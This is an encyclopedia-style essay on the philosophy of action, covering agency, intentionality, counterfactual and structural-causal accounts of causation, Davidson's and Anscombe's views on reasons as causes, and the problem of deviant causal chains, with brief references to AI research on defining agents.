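# Agency, intentionality and causal structure in the philosophy of mind

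## What agency, intentionality and causal dependence mean

An agent is a being or system with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are the usual example. Philosophers disagree about what the capacity requires, and so about whether ants, bacteria or computer programs have it. Since the 1950s most have tied being an agent to acting intentionally, or on purpose, and many explain intentional action by a causal link between a person's reasons and what the person does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper by AI researchers mostly at DeepMind, proposes a definition that does not refer to beliefs or desires. It defines agents as systems that would change how they select actions if those actions had different effects on the world.

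In a loose sense, almost everything acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns. Ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird seem to do something that a fire does not, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle holds that a person knitting a sweater does something different again. Whenever someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of the first fact once we take away the second. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, nobody has raised it. Many theories of action try to identify what must be added to a movement to make it an action, though some philosophers deny that an action consists of a movement plus something else.

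### Three words with one root

The belief that it is raining is about rain, and so is the hope that the rain will stop. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, though perhaps not the word. The word's root is the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it by comparing the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. A mental state can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a reader loves the fictional Anna Karenina.

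An *intention* is the state of mind of being settled on doing something, which goes further than wanting to do it. Intentions have intentionality, since the intention to go out is about going out. Beliefs, fears and hatreds have it too, but most of them don't settle what to do. The word "intention" also covers the aim with which a person does something, as when she puts on her coat with the intention of going out. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped most later discussion, at first thought that talk of intentions only redescribed actions in terms of a desire and a belief. He later accepted that this leaves out intentions for the future. A person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe.

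*Acting intentionally* describes something a person does, such as leaving a room on purpose rather than sleepwalking out of it. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", but it does if she replies "for no particular reason", because she then accepts that the question was fair to ask.

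Acting intentionally is not the same as carrying out an intention. Someone who intends to skip breakfast, and then skips it because he forgot about breakfast altogether, does what he intended but does not do it intentionally. Whether someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it is more disputed. In one example, a man takes a job pumping water into the cistern of a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping for the pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the household intentionally although he neither intends nor wants to. Anscombe, who invented the man at the pump, held that if he can say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, his answer falls outside the range that marks an action as intentional. Philosophers of action rely a good deal on verdicts about such cases, yet these two careful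 treatments of nearly the same case disagree.

The adjective "intentional" can also confuse readers, because it means "on purpose" only in "intentional action". In philosophy, "intentional states" are states that are about something, chiefly beliefs and desires. The word has the same sense in "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it.

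### The standard conception of agency

Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. She turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally. Alerting him is still something she did, though it would not have been if her arm had struck the switch while she slept. The usual explanation is that she alerted him by intentionally turning on the light. Philosophers disagree about whether alerting him was the same action as turning on the light, under another description, or a second action that came about through the first. On both views, a person acts only if she does something intentionally.

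That priority is one of two claims in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception. The other is that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, which combines a goal (she wants to see) with a belief about how to reach it (the switch will help). Anscombe and the early Davidson held that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same thing. Most philosophers now hold only that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally, which allows some intentional acts, such as idle humming, to be done for no reason. On the standard conception, a being is an agent if and only if it has the capacity to act intentionally.

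The *standard theory of action* adds a causal claim to the conception of agency as the capacity for intentional action. It holds that an action is intentional because mental states that rationalise it caused it in the right way. Davidson accepted both the conception and the theory. Anscombe accepted the conception but rejected the theory, and held that a motive is "not a cause at all". A problem for the causal theory is therefore not necessarily a problem for the conception. Some philosophers do reject the conception. Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor, for instance, place the source of agency in a power to initiate action, which an agent may use spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent.

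### Counterfactual dependence

Both the causal theory and the 2022 proposal rest on claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked the egg, she would not have eaten it, so her eating it *depends counterfactually* on her cracking it. David Lewis built a theory of causation on this kind of dependence in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) records two conditions that Lewis attached. First, the events must be distinct. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it does not cause saying it loudly. Second, the past is held fixed when we suppose that an event did not happen. If Gretta had not eaten the egg, she would still have cracked and fried it, so the cracking does not depend on the eating. This condition rules out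 reasoning backwards that if she had not eaten the egg, she could not have cracked it.

Lewis thought that dependence of this kind is enough for causation, but causation can occur without it. For example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, while Billy stands by, ready to throw a rock if she doesn't. Suzy's throw causes the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

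Lewis replied that one event causes another if a chain of dependence connects them. Once Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy is no longer going to throw, so the shattering depends on the rock's flight, which depends on Suzy's throw. Her throw is therefore a cause of the shattering. Ned Hall then changed the story so that both of them throw. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's passes through the place where the bottle had been. The chain now fails because the shattering doesn't depend on the flight of Suzy's rock. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

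Another repair, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), allows an event to count as a cause if the outcome depends on it when some other facts are held at their actual values. They discuss the version in which Billy waits, throwing exactly if Suzy does not, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. Without Suzy's throw, Billy would throw and the bottle would still shatter. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw can count as a cause.

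Anyone who explains agency by causal dependence must choose what, if anything, to hold fixed. For example, a man takes the stairs for the sake of his health, unaware that the lift is out of order. If he had not cared about his health, he would have tried the lift, found it broken and taken the stairs anyway. His health is his reason for climbing, but his climbing depends on his caring about it only if we hold something else fixed, such as his never trying the lift.

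### Interventions, models and policies

Structural causal models make such choices explicit. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. A minimal example, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), has two variables. *S* is 1 if Suzy throws a rock at a window and 0 if she does not. *W* is 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. The equation for the window is *W* = *S*. Suzy's throw has no cause inside the model, so its value comes from outside.

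Interventions give the equation *W* = *S* a direction, although as written it looks as though it could run either way. An *intervention* is a change from outside that overrides the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations alone. If someone holds Suzy's arm, so that *S* = 0, the window stays whole because *W* = *S* still applies. If Suzy instead stays at home and somebody breaks the window with a hammer, *W* = 1 replaces *W* = *S*, but *S* remains 0 because breaking the window does not make it true that Suzy threw.

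But a passer-by who finds the window broken, knows the model and has no reason to suspect a hammer can infer that she did. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* illustrates the difference with a house. Someone who sees the lights on infers that somebody is home, but not if they switched the lights on themselves.

So far we have taken Suzy's throw as a given. If we treat it as a decision instead, the model has no equation for *S* until we supply a *policy*. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online, which will affect attendance and, through attendance, test results. The lecturer's policy is a function that takes whatever the lecturer can observe, and optionally a random element, and returns a choice. With a policy in place, the model is again an ordinary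 structural causal model, with a definite probability for every outcome. In the window model Suzy observes nothing, so her policy can only be to always throw, never throw, or throw with some fixed probability. If she could see whether anyone was standing behind the glass, "throw only if nobody is there" would also be a policy.

A policy in this sense involves no deliberation. A machine that throws a rock at the window every minute has the same policy as a girl who always throws.

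Suzy and the machine may still differ in what they would do if the window were different. Suppose the owner fits unbreakable glass and tells everyone before anybody throws. The equation *W* = *S* is replaced by *W* = 0, and this time the change is to how the window responds to rocks in general. If Suzy was throwing in order to break the window, she will probably stop, while the machine will carry on. Their policies were identical, but they differ in how those policies depend on the effects of throwing.

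### Dependence or content

This dependence may be what makes Suzy an agent and the machine a mere mechanism. Or it may be a symptom, and Suzy may be an agent because she wants the window broken and believes that a rock will break it. Does agency consist in a pattern of dependence between a system's actions and their effects, or does it also require mental states with content?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) requires agents to have states with content, defining an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Most defenders of the standard theory add that these states must really exist inside the agent and have the right contents. On Dennett's less demanding view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts usefully and extensively is by definition an intentional system. If that is right,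 the two answers may not be rivals, since having beliefs and desires would consist only in a rich enough pattern of behaviour. List expects many people to find this view too dependent on the interpreter.

The case against requiring content for agency starts from simple organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 (as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency) that bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to maintain themselves, and that this is a minimal form of agency with no mental representation of a goal. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related complaint that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary kinds. A defender of the standard theory can reasonably reply that it is a theory of one important kind of agency rather than of all agency, but this gives up the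 claim that agency as such requires beliefs and desires.

Papers on AI sometimes leave open whether agency requires intentionality, even when they seem to settle it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) drops the requirement that agents have mental states analogous to human ones, because a robot may cross a room successfully without humanlike beliefs about the room. That robot could still have states that are about the room. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is more guarded, and describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals.

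Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Counterexamples can refute a definition by presenting a clear agent without the pattern or a clear non-agent with it, but only for people who share the verdict on the case. Formal definitions and theorems can establish what a criterion implies and whether an experimenter could detect it, but not whether the thing defined is agency. Experiments on animals and AI systems can show whether a particular creature or program adapts when its actions stop producing good results, but they are weaker evidence about content. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behaviour can easily mislead us about what is happening inside a system. Surveys can show what people ordinarily call intentional, which matters a lot if a theory is meant to capture the everyday concept and much less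 if it is meant to replace it.

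## Reasons as causes of action

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, the orthodox view was that reasons do not cause actions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and Causes*, many philosophers thought the relation between a reason and an action was logical. A. I. Melden, for example, discussed a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. Once we learn that he is signalling, we understand what he is doing, and Melden thought that citing causes would add nothing to this understanding.

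### The agent with two reasons

Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions. The 1963 paper, now the first of Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), starts from the claim that someone who does a thing for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which he called a *pro attitude*, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair her *primary reason*. If she flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light, her primary reason is that desire together with the belief that flipping the switch will turn on the light. Pro attitudes include ordinary desires, moral principles and passing urges, and a person can have one without thinking well of its object. Davidson's example is a man who longs all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

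A primary reason shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. But a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire, with the belief that the poison will satisfy it, makes sense of the poisoning. Even if the poisoner acts only on the second desire, the first makes sense of the act equally well, so something else must distinguish them. Davidson's answer was that the poisoner acts *because* of the second desire, and that this "because" is causal.

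Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, sets out the argument for treating reasons as causes. A person may have reasons that would rationalise her action and yet not act for them, so explaining what she did requires some further connection between her reason and her action. Causation is the best candidate, so we should take the reasons that explain actions to be causes of them. Someone could undermine this argument by finding a better candidate. Davidson seems to have known this, since he wrote that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for his kind of scheme was that nothing else promised to explain the connection.

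Melden's alternative was to place the action in its context. The driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do so. This may not be enough to make the action signalling, because he could have raised his arm in the same circumstances to wave to a friend. The context shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

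### The logical connection argument

Melden also argued that reasons cannot be causes, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal one. Melden concluded that the desire and the action are not logically distinct, so the desire cannot cause the action.

Davidson replied that logical relations hold between descriptions, whereas causal relations hold between the events described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates the point with sunburn. By definition, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things, and the sun does cause the burn. More generally, if one event caused another, we can describe the first as "the cause of the second". It is then trivially true that the cause of the second event caused the second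 event, but the first event still caused the second. The logical link between reasons and actions is also looser than Melden's argument requires, since someone can want to turn on the light and not do it, or turn it on without having wanted to.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a related objection. A man who does something because of a threat would not necessarily do it again in the same circumstances, so reasons, unlike ordinary causes, do not seem to involve general laws. Davidson answered that we often recognise a cause without knowing the law. He could see that a rock had broken a window, but he could not have said which blows break which windows. The law also need not use the words we use to describe the events. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported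 on those pages. Any laws behind our reasons and actions may similarly be laws of neurology or physics, stated without reference to reasons.

These replies answer objections to the causal view but do not directly support it. That support still has to come from the case of the agent with two reasons.

### One action under several descriptions

Davidson agreed with Anscombe that a woman who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar performs one action, which can be described in several ways. Her wish to turn on the light explains why she flipped the switch, but it is not a reason for alerting a burglar. Davidson therefore defined primary reasons relative to descriptions. A primary reason for an action under a given description consists of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

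In a 1971 essay, Davidson turned this into a test of agency, by which a person is the agent of whatever he does intentionally under some description. In his example, three people spill coffee. The first does it on purpose, the second means to spill it but thinks it is tea, and the third spills it because somebody jogs his hand. The second does not intentionally spill coffee, but he does intentionally spill what is in his cup, and these are the same event. He is therefore the agent of the spill, and the third person is not.

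On Davidson's view, if a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, her killing him is the same event as the movement of her hand, described by what it led to. The killing is therefore over as soon as her hand stops moving, even if the king dies hours later. This sounds odd, but Davidson accepted it: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Philosophers who count the pouring and the killing as separate actions avoid the oddity, but they have to explain what the queen was still doing after she had emptied the vial.

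On Davidson's version of the standard theory, an action is a bodily movement that a primary reason both causes and rationalises under some description. He did not think these conditions were sufficient, because the right mental states can cause the right movement in the wrong way (a *deviant causal chain*). He also looked for a mark of agency that did not rely on the notion of intention, but reported in 1971 that he had not found one.

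### Anscombe's alternative

Anscombe's account begins from the same point about descriptions but does not appeal to causes. Fritts retells Anscombe's pump example with a woman who means to poison the Nazis living in a house. If we ask why she is moving her hand up and down, the answer is that she is pumping water. If we ask why she is pumping, the answer is that she is poisoning the well. Each answer gives a wider description of what she is already doing. Together, the answers show her intention without referring to any event in her mind before her hand moved.

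Anscombe also held that the woman knows that she is pumping without watching her arm. She called this *practical knowledge*, and explained it by comparing a man's shopping list with the record of a detective who follows him round the shops. If the record does not match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the list does not match, the mistake is in what the man bought. A person's knowledge of what she is doing intentionally is like the list, because what she does is supposed to conform to it. Anscombe therefore called such knowledge the cause "of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean a formal cause, which makes the movements the action they are without setting them off, as a plan makes a heap of bricks into a house.

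Anscombe did not deny that mental events can produce behaviour. Seeing a face at the window may make someone jump and knock a cup off the table, though he has no reason for knocking it over. But she did not think an inner event could settle what someone intends. A man who pumps poisoned water for his wages cannot make it true that he intends only to earn them by telling himself so while he pumps. In a passage in Leiter Reports (2011), Frederick Stoutland contrasts her view with Davidson's in terms of directness. For Davidson, our beliefs and desires move our fingers, which move the light switch, whereas for Anscombe, acting is exercising a power to move one's body, and the action itself extends beyond the body to the light.

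Davidson gave a counterexample to the claim that people must know everything they are doing intentionally. A man is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He can't tell whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Davidson kept the weaker requirement that people know what they are doing under some description, which the man meets because he knows that he is writing.

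The poisoner is a harder case for Anscombe because, when asked "Why?", the poisoner may sincerely answer "to save Charles pain" and be wrong. If people can be wrong about their reasons, something other than their answers must determine which reason they acted on.

### Counterfactuals without causes

Opponents of Davidson have since proposed several other accounts of what makes a reason the one for which a person acted. Carl Ginet appeals to an intention that accompanies the action. If the poisoner intends by this act to get Charles out of the way, that is the reason, whether or not the intention caused anything. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to the agent's goal, and hold that explanation by goals is a basic kind of explanation that does not reduce to causal explanation.

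Guido Löhrer and Sehon (2016) use counterfactuals to identify an agent's goal. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from them, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would still have eaten it if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy. Her reason is therefore that it is healthy, although its taste could have been her reason. Fritts applies a similar test to a woman who buys eggs while planning omelettes for dinner, an Easter egg hunt and an experiment with eggs. If she would put the eggs back on hearing that nobody wants omelettes any more, she is buying them for the omelettes.

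These tests are sensible, and we use them all the time. But Fritts reports an objection from the philosopher Sarah Paul, who asked what makes the counterfactuals true. A causal theorist can say that Mary's concern for her health is among the causes of her eating, so without it she would have stopped. Sehon says that the counterfactuals hold because of what Mary is aiming at. Wilson thought it simply a fundamental fact about agency that people without a goal do not try to act.

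In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru grants that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have each answered Davidson's original question, but finds Wilson's fundamental fact hard to accept. Someone who has hardly slept may eat a whole pie meant for the evening's guests, then eat sensibly again after a good night's rest. The sleep explains the difference, which suggests that acting on one's reasons is not a basic feature of the world. People also do what they have reason to do far more often than they would by chance. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not.

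Sehon holds that every goal-directed action has some physical causal story, but that these stories share no physical property. Capraru replies that this may be true, but that cognitive science might still find a common story where physics does not, much as biologists explain adaptation by natural selection without defining it in terms of physics. Capraru does not claim to have refuted the other side, since some unknown common cause might produce first our reasons and then the actions that fit them. But nobody has identified such a cause, and until someone does, the view that reasons cause actions is clearly the better explanation.

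One can also reply to the asparagus case more directly. Suppose the asparagus had been healthy but Mary had believed that it was not. Presumably she would have left it on the plate, so her eating depends on her belief about the asparagus, whatever the asparagus is really like. If David Lewis was right that counterfactual dependence between distinct events is enough for causation, then coming to hold that belief was a cause of her eating. Löhrer and Sehon can reject Lewis's theory or deny that the belief and the eating are related as distinct events, but they need some such claim because the counterfactuals alone do not rule out causation.

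Counterfactual tests can also pick out the wrong reason, or none. In Capraru's example, a shopper goes to the supermarket because avocados are cheaper on Thursdays. He is running out of yogurt too, but never thinks about it. Had the shop cancelled the discount, he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. The cheap avocados are his reason, yet he would have made the trip without the discount. The yogurt is a backup, like Billy standing by with his rock. The test gives the right answer if we hold fixed that the shopper does not look at his list, and defenders of either view can do that. The example therefore refutes the simple test but does not favor either side in the dispute about causes.

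### Why intentions are not beliefs and desires

Davidson's primary reasons contain no intentions. When he later examined intentions for the future, he found them the hardest part of the subject and came to regard intending as the basic notion on which acting intentionally depends.

Michael Bratman gave the most influential argument for treating intentions as distinct mental states. I may want clean teeth and believe that I can get them only by going to the dentist, yet do nothing for months. Once I form an intention to go on Tuesday morning, I stop weighing whether to go, start planning how to get there, and refuse other appointments for that morning. A desire does not have these effects. I can also sensibly want both to see the dentist at nine on Tuesday and to be asleep then, but I cannot sensibly intend both. Adding a stronger desire or another belief would not impose this consistency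 requirement, so an intention cannot be a combination of desires and beliefs.

Most defenders of the standard theory have accepted the point and lengthened the causal chain. In the version David Velleman described in 1992, a desire for an end and a belief about the means cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. Bratman's argument thus corrects Davidson's list of causes but does not support the view that actions have no mental causes.

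### The missing agent

Velleman described this chain in order to object that it seems to leave out the agent. He started from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people can disown their own motives. An addict may take a drug because he craves it, while wishing that the craving did not move him. A desire and a belief cause what he does, but Velleman held that they do not "add up to the agent's being involved". He concluded that the theory needs an attitude that no agent can disown, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman appealed instead to policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons, since such policies help to unify a person's life over time.

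Alfred Mele thinks this search is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, he points out that agents deliberate and decide, which no desire can do, so a desire could stand in for the agent only metaphorically. The addict does take part in what he does, though defectively. The standard theory is an account of acting intentionally and is not meant to cover more admirable forms of agency, such as self-control. This seems right about the addict. He may plan for days to get the drug, and it would be strange to say he was not involved.

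Mele's reply does less to answer *Agency and Actions* (Hornsby 2004), which denies that the standard theory describes even ordinary agency. Hornsby points out that people sometimes do something intentionally by not moving. One person decides against taking a chocolate, and another lets the telephone ring because she does not want to be disturbed. The standard theory takes an action to be a bodily movement with mental causes, and in these cases there is no movement to be caused. Whether someone moves also seems to make no difference to how we explain what they do. If a woman ruins a show to take revenge on the producer, her desire for revenge explains what she did whether she drugged the leading performer or simply failed to turn up. Hornsby infers that such explanations tell us why a person did something, not why an event occurred. Bratman adds more mental states to the theory, but this does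 not fix the problem.

Hornsby's examples show that not every exercise of agency is a bodily movement. They do less damage to the idea that desires make a causal difference, and Hornsby herself accepts causal claims of the form "she did it because she wanted to". In a structural causal model, a variable for whether the woman turns up can take the value 0, and that value can depend on whether she wants revenge. A theory of agency built on dependence between variables therefore avoids the objection about missing events. It would meet Hornsby's other demand, that the explanation be about the woman herself, only if we can regard her as made up of the states the variables describe.

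Some philosophers restore the agent's role by treating her as a cause in her own right. On Roderick Chisholm's view, the person causes the action, and this causation does not reduce to causation by events inside her. Davidson replied with a dilemma about simple actions such as moving a finger. If causing the action is a separate event, it is either a further action, in which case moving the finger was not simple, or a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than agency itself. If it is not a separate event, then "she caused the action" means only that she performed it. Hornsby avoids the dilemma by holding that agents cause the results of their actions, not the actions themselves. Someone who puts down her tea causes the cup to be on the table, but she does not cause her putting it there.

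### What the cases can establish

Cases like these work best against general claims, which a single counterexample can refute. If letting the telephone ring is something a person does, then not all doings are movements. The man with the carbon copies is likewise a counterexample to the claim that we know everything we do intentionally. Both arguments depend on readers sharing a verdict about the case, but few people would dispute either verdict.

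In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Davidson's two-reasons case, Larry has two reasons to go to Gus the Barber, to get a haircut and to buy a bottle of cream soda. We stipulate that he goes for the haircut. Causalists and their opponents agree that this differs from going for the soda, so any theory of acting for a reason must account for the difference. But the stipulation leaves open what the difference is, and Ginet can describe the same trip by mentioning only what Larry intends. It also does not follow that every real customer with two reasons goes for just one of them. The better evidence for causation is how regularly people's actions fit their reasons, which is a fact about how people behave that an invented case cannot establish.

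## Deviant causal chains and sensitivity to reasons

Even if reasons cause actions, as Davidson argued, they make an action intentional only if they cause it in the right way. Philosophers have tried for fifty years to say what that way is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency calls deviant causal chains the most serious problem the standard theory has faced.

### The climber, the nephew and the wild pigs

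Davidson (1973), in *Freedom to Act*, imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They caused him to let go, and they would have rationalised letting go on purpose, but he did not let go on purpose. Like a sneeze, his letting go seems not to have been an action at all. Requiring that the desire and belief first produce a further desire, to loosen his hold, does not help, because that desire might unnerve him too.

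Roderick Chisholm had described a similar case in 1966. In the version given in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), a man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. This desire upsets him so badly that he can no longer steer his car, and he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. The man isn't controlling the car, and he doesn't know who is in front of it. Suppose instead that he keeps control but drives too fast because he is agitated. Killing the pedestrian is now something he does, but he still does not kill his uncle intentionally, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. So a desire can be satisfied by accident even when it causes the action that satisfies it.

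In the third case, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses badly. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but few people would say without hesitation that he killed his victim intentionally.

Philosophers call the climber's case *basic deviance*, because the chain goes wrong between the mental states and the movement. The pigs case is *consequential deviance*, where the chain goes wrong between the movement and its result. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the consequential problem, but the basic one seemed "insurmountable" to him.

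He still kept the causal theory. He wanted to show that acting with an intention involves nothing more mysterious than desires, beliefs and movements, and he did not need a definition for that. He also thought that anyone who spelled out the right way would no longer have to mention causes, because they would have a law stating the conditions under which people act, which he did not expect anyone to find.

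George Wilson and Scott Sehon, who explain actions by goals instead of causes, take this failure as evidence for their view. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, replies that their accounts have the same problem. In one of his cases, Andy, a terrible basketball player, throws the ball wildly, intending to score by that very movement. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that starts a fan, and the fan blows the ball into the hoop. Andy threw the ball in order to score, and he scored, but he did not score intentionally. The case does not refute Carl Ginet's non-causal account, which covers only what it takes to throw *in order to* score. But an account of scoring intentionally has to exclude scoring by way of the fan, and Andy's goal does not exclude it.

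### Proximate causes and plans

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, Alfred Mele requires that forming the intention be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's case, where nervousness comes in between. But nerve impulses and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action, so we need to know which intermediate links are allowed.

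Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, shows how hard it is to say which causal chains make a movement intentional. A gunman is about to fire, unaware that an accident has severed the nerve to his trigger finger. Lightning strikes nearby and sends a current down the rest of the nerve, and the finger moves exactly as he intended. In this case his intention did not cause the movement. But suppose the impulse from his brain attracted the lightning. His intention then causes the movement, and no fit of nerves intervenes, yet there is still a strong case for denying that he moved his finger intentionally. If a prosthetic device had bridged the gap in the nerve, we would have no such doubts. The device and the lightning occupy the same place in the chain, so the number of links cannot explain the difference.

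Another repair requires events to follow the agent's plan. This works for the case of the pigs, since the man planned to kill with a bullet, but it is too strict in other cases. Pears describes a gunner whose shells drift to the right. The gunsight corrects for the drift, but the gunner doesn't know this and believes that he is pointing the barrel straight at the target and that the shell flies straight. He is wrong on both counts, but he still hits the target intentionally.

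Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that the plan condition is also too weak. Suppose the killer plans to hit his victim in the chest, and the bullet does, but a bulletproof vest stops it and the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill her, but Di Nucci could then invent another mishap. Eventually the plan would contain more detail than any real killer has in mind. Plans are also little help with the climber, because people don't usually plan how to open their hands.

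### What the climber's hands would have done

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith proposed a different kind of condition, about how the movement would have varied. Peacocke's condition, *differential explanation*, is roughly that the details of the intention must explain the details of the movement, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement.

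A coarser test, based only on whether the act depends counterfactually on the agent's desire and belief, would not be enough. If the climber had not wanted to be rid of the weight, he would have stayed calm and held on. If he had believed all along that the rope was tied to his harness, so that letting go would achieve nothing, he would presumably have stayed calm too. His letting go therefore depends on both, so the test would not distinguish him from a murderer.

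The difference lies in how each climber would have responded if the details had changed. If he had wanted to lower the other man slowly, a climber acting on purpose would have eased his grip a little at a time, but the unnerved climber's hands would have slackened just as they did. If the rope had been stickier, a murderer would have opened his fingers wider or shaken the rope loose. The nervous climber's hands would have loosened as before, and the rope would have stayed where it was. If, just as his grip began to go, the climber had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, a murderer would have reached for the latch, while the nervous climber's hands would have kept loosening without releasing the rope.

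Someone could change the case so that the more weight the climber wants to shed, the more he trembles and the wider his hands open. His movement would then be sensitive to his desire in one respect. A defender of the condition can require the movement to be sensitive to more things, including the stickiness of the rope and the presence of the latch. If the trembling met all of these demands, it would serve the same function as ordinary muscular control, and the case would no longer be obviously deviant.

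The sensitivity condition also improves on a proposal by Markus Schlosser, which Di Nucci discusses. Schlosser holds that mental states must cause an action in virtue of their content, and that they cannot do so through nervousness, which has no content. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when he kicks a ball, his leg makes many movements that his wish to kick it does not represent. These movements are no problem for the sensitivity condition. Tännsjö does not think about the exact height of his foot, but the height would have been different if he had wanted to kick the ball over a fence.

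### Guidance and repeatable control

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action when the person is guiding it while it happens. He thought philosophers were wrong to look instead to the mental states that come before the movement, since any such states might produce it by accident. Frankfurt called behaviour *purposive* when some mechanism is ready to correct its course if anything interferes, even if no correction is ever made. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may never touch the wheel or the brake, but he is guiding the car because he is prepared and able to intervene. The climber is not guiding his hands in this sense.

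Frankfurt meant guidance to replace the causal theory, but many causal theorists adopted the idea. Kieran Setiya, for example, says that in a basic action the agent's desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it. Neither version is complete without an account of what makes the guidance *the agent's*. When a person's pupils adjust to changes in light, some mechanism guides them, but the person does not. If we can only say that an agent guides a movement when she, and not merely a part of her, controls it, we have not explained agency in terms of anything else.

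Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, tries to define control without this circularity, by how often someone would succeed. In one example, Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, as he intended. He lacks control because he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher or one mile per hour faster. Control comes in degrees. Suppose Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 varied circumstances. He hits it 11 times, and the dart lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. These rates measure how much control he has at each level of accuracy.

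Shepherd then defines non-deviant causation by two conditions. The match between what the agent intends and what she does must be within her normal range over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. It must also come about by the causal pathways that normally produce her successes. Neither trembling hands nor stampeding pigs normally produce her successes, so both kinds of deviance fail the second condition.

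Much depends on which circumstances count as well chosen. Murderous thoughts might always unnerve a particular climber and make him lose his grip. If he has the same thought on the same sort of rope in every circumstance in the set, his nervousness will bring about the result he wants every time. Shepherd can answer that a fair set must include sticky ropes and safety latches. This is a good answer, but it relies on the variations that the sensitivity condition requires.

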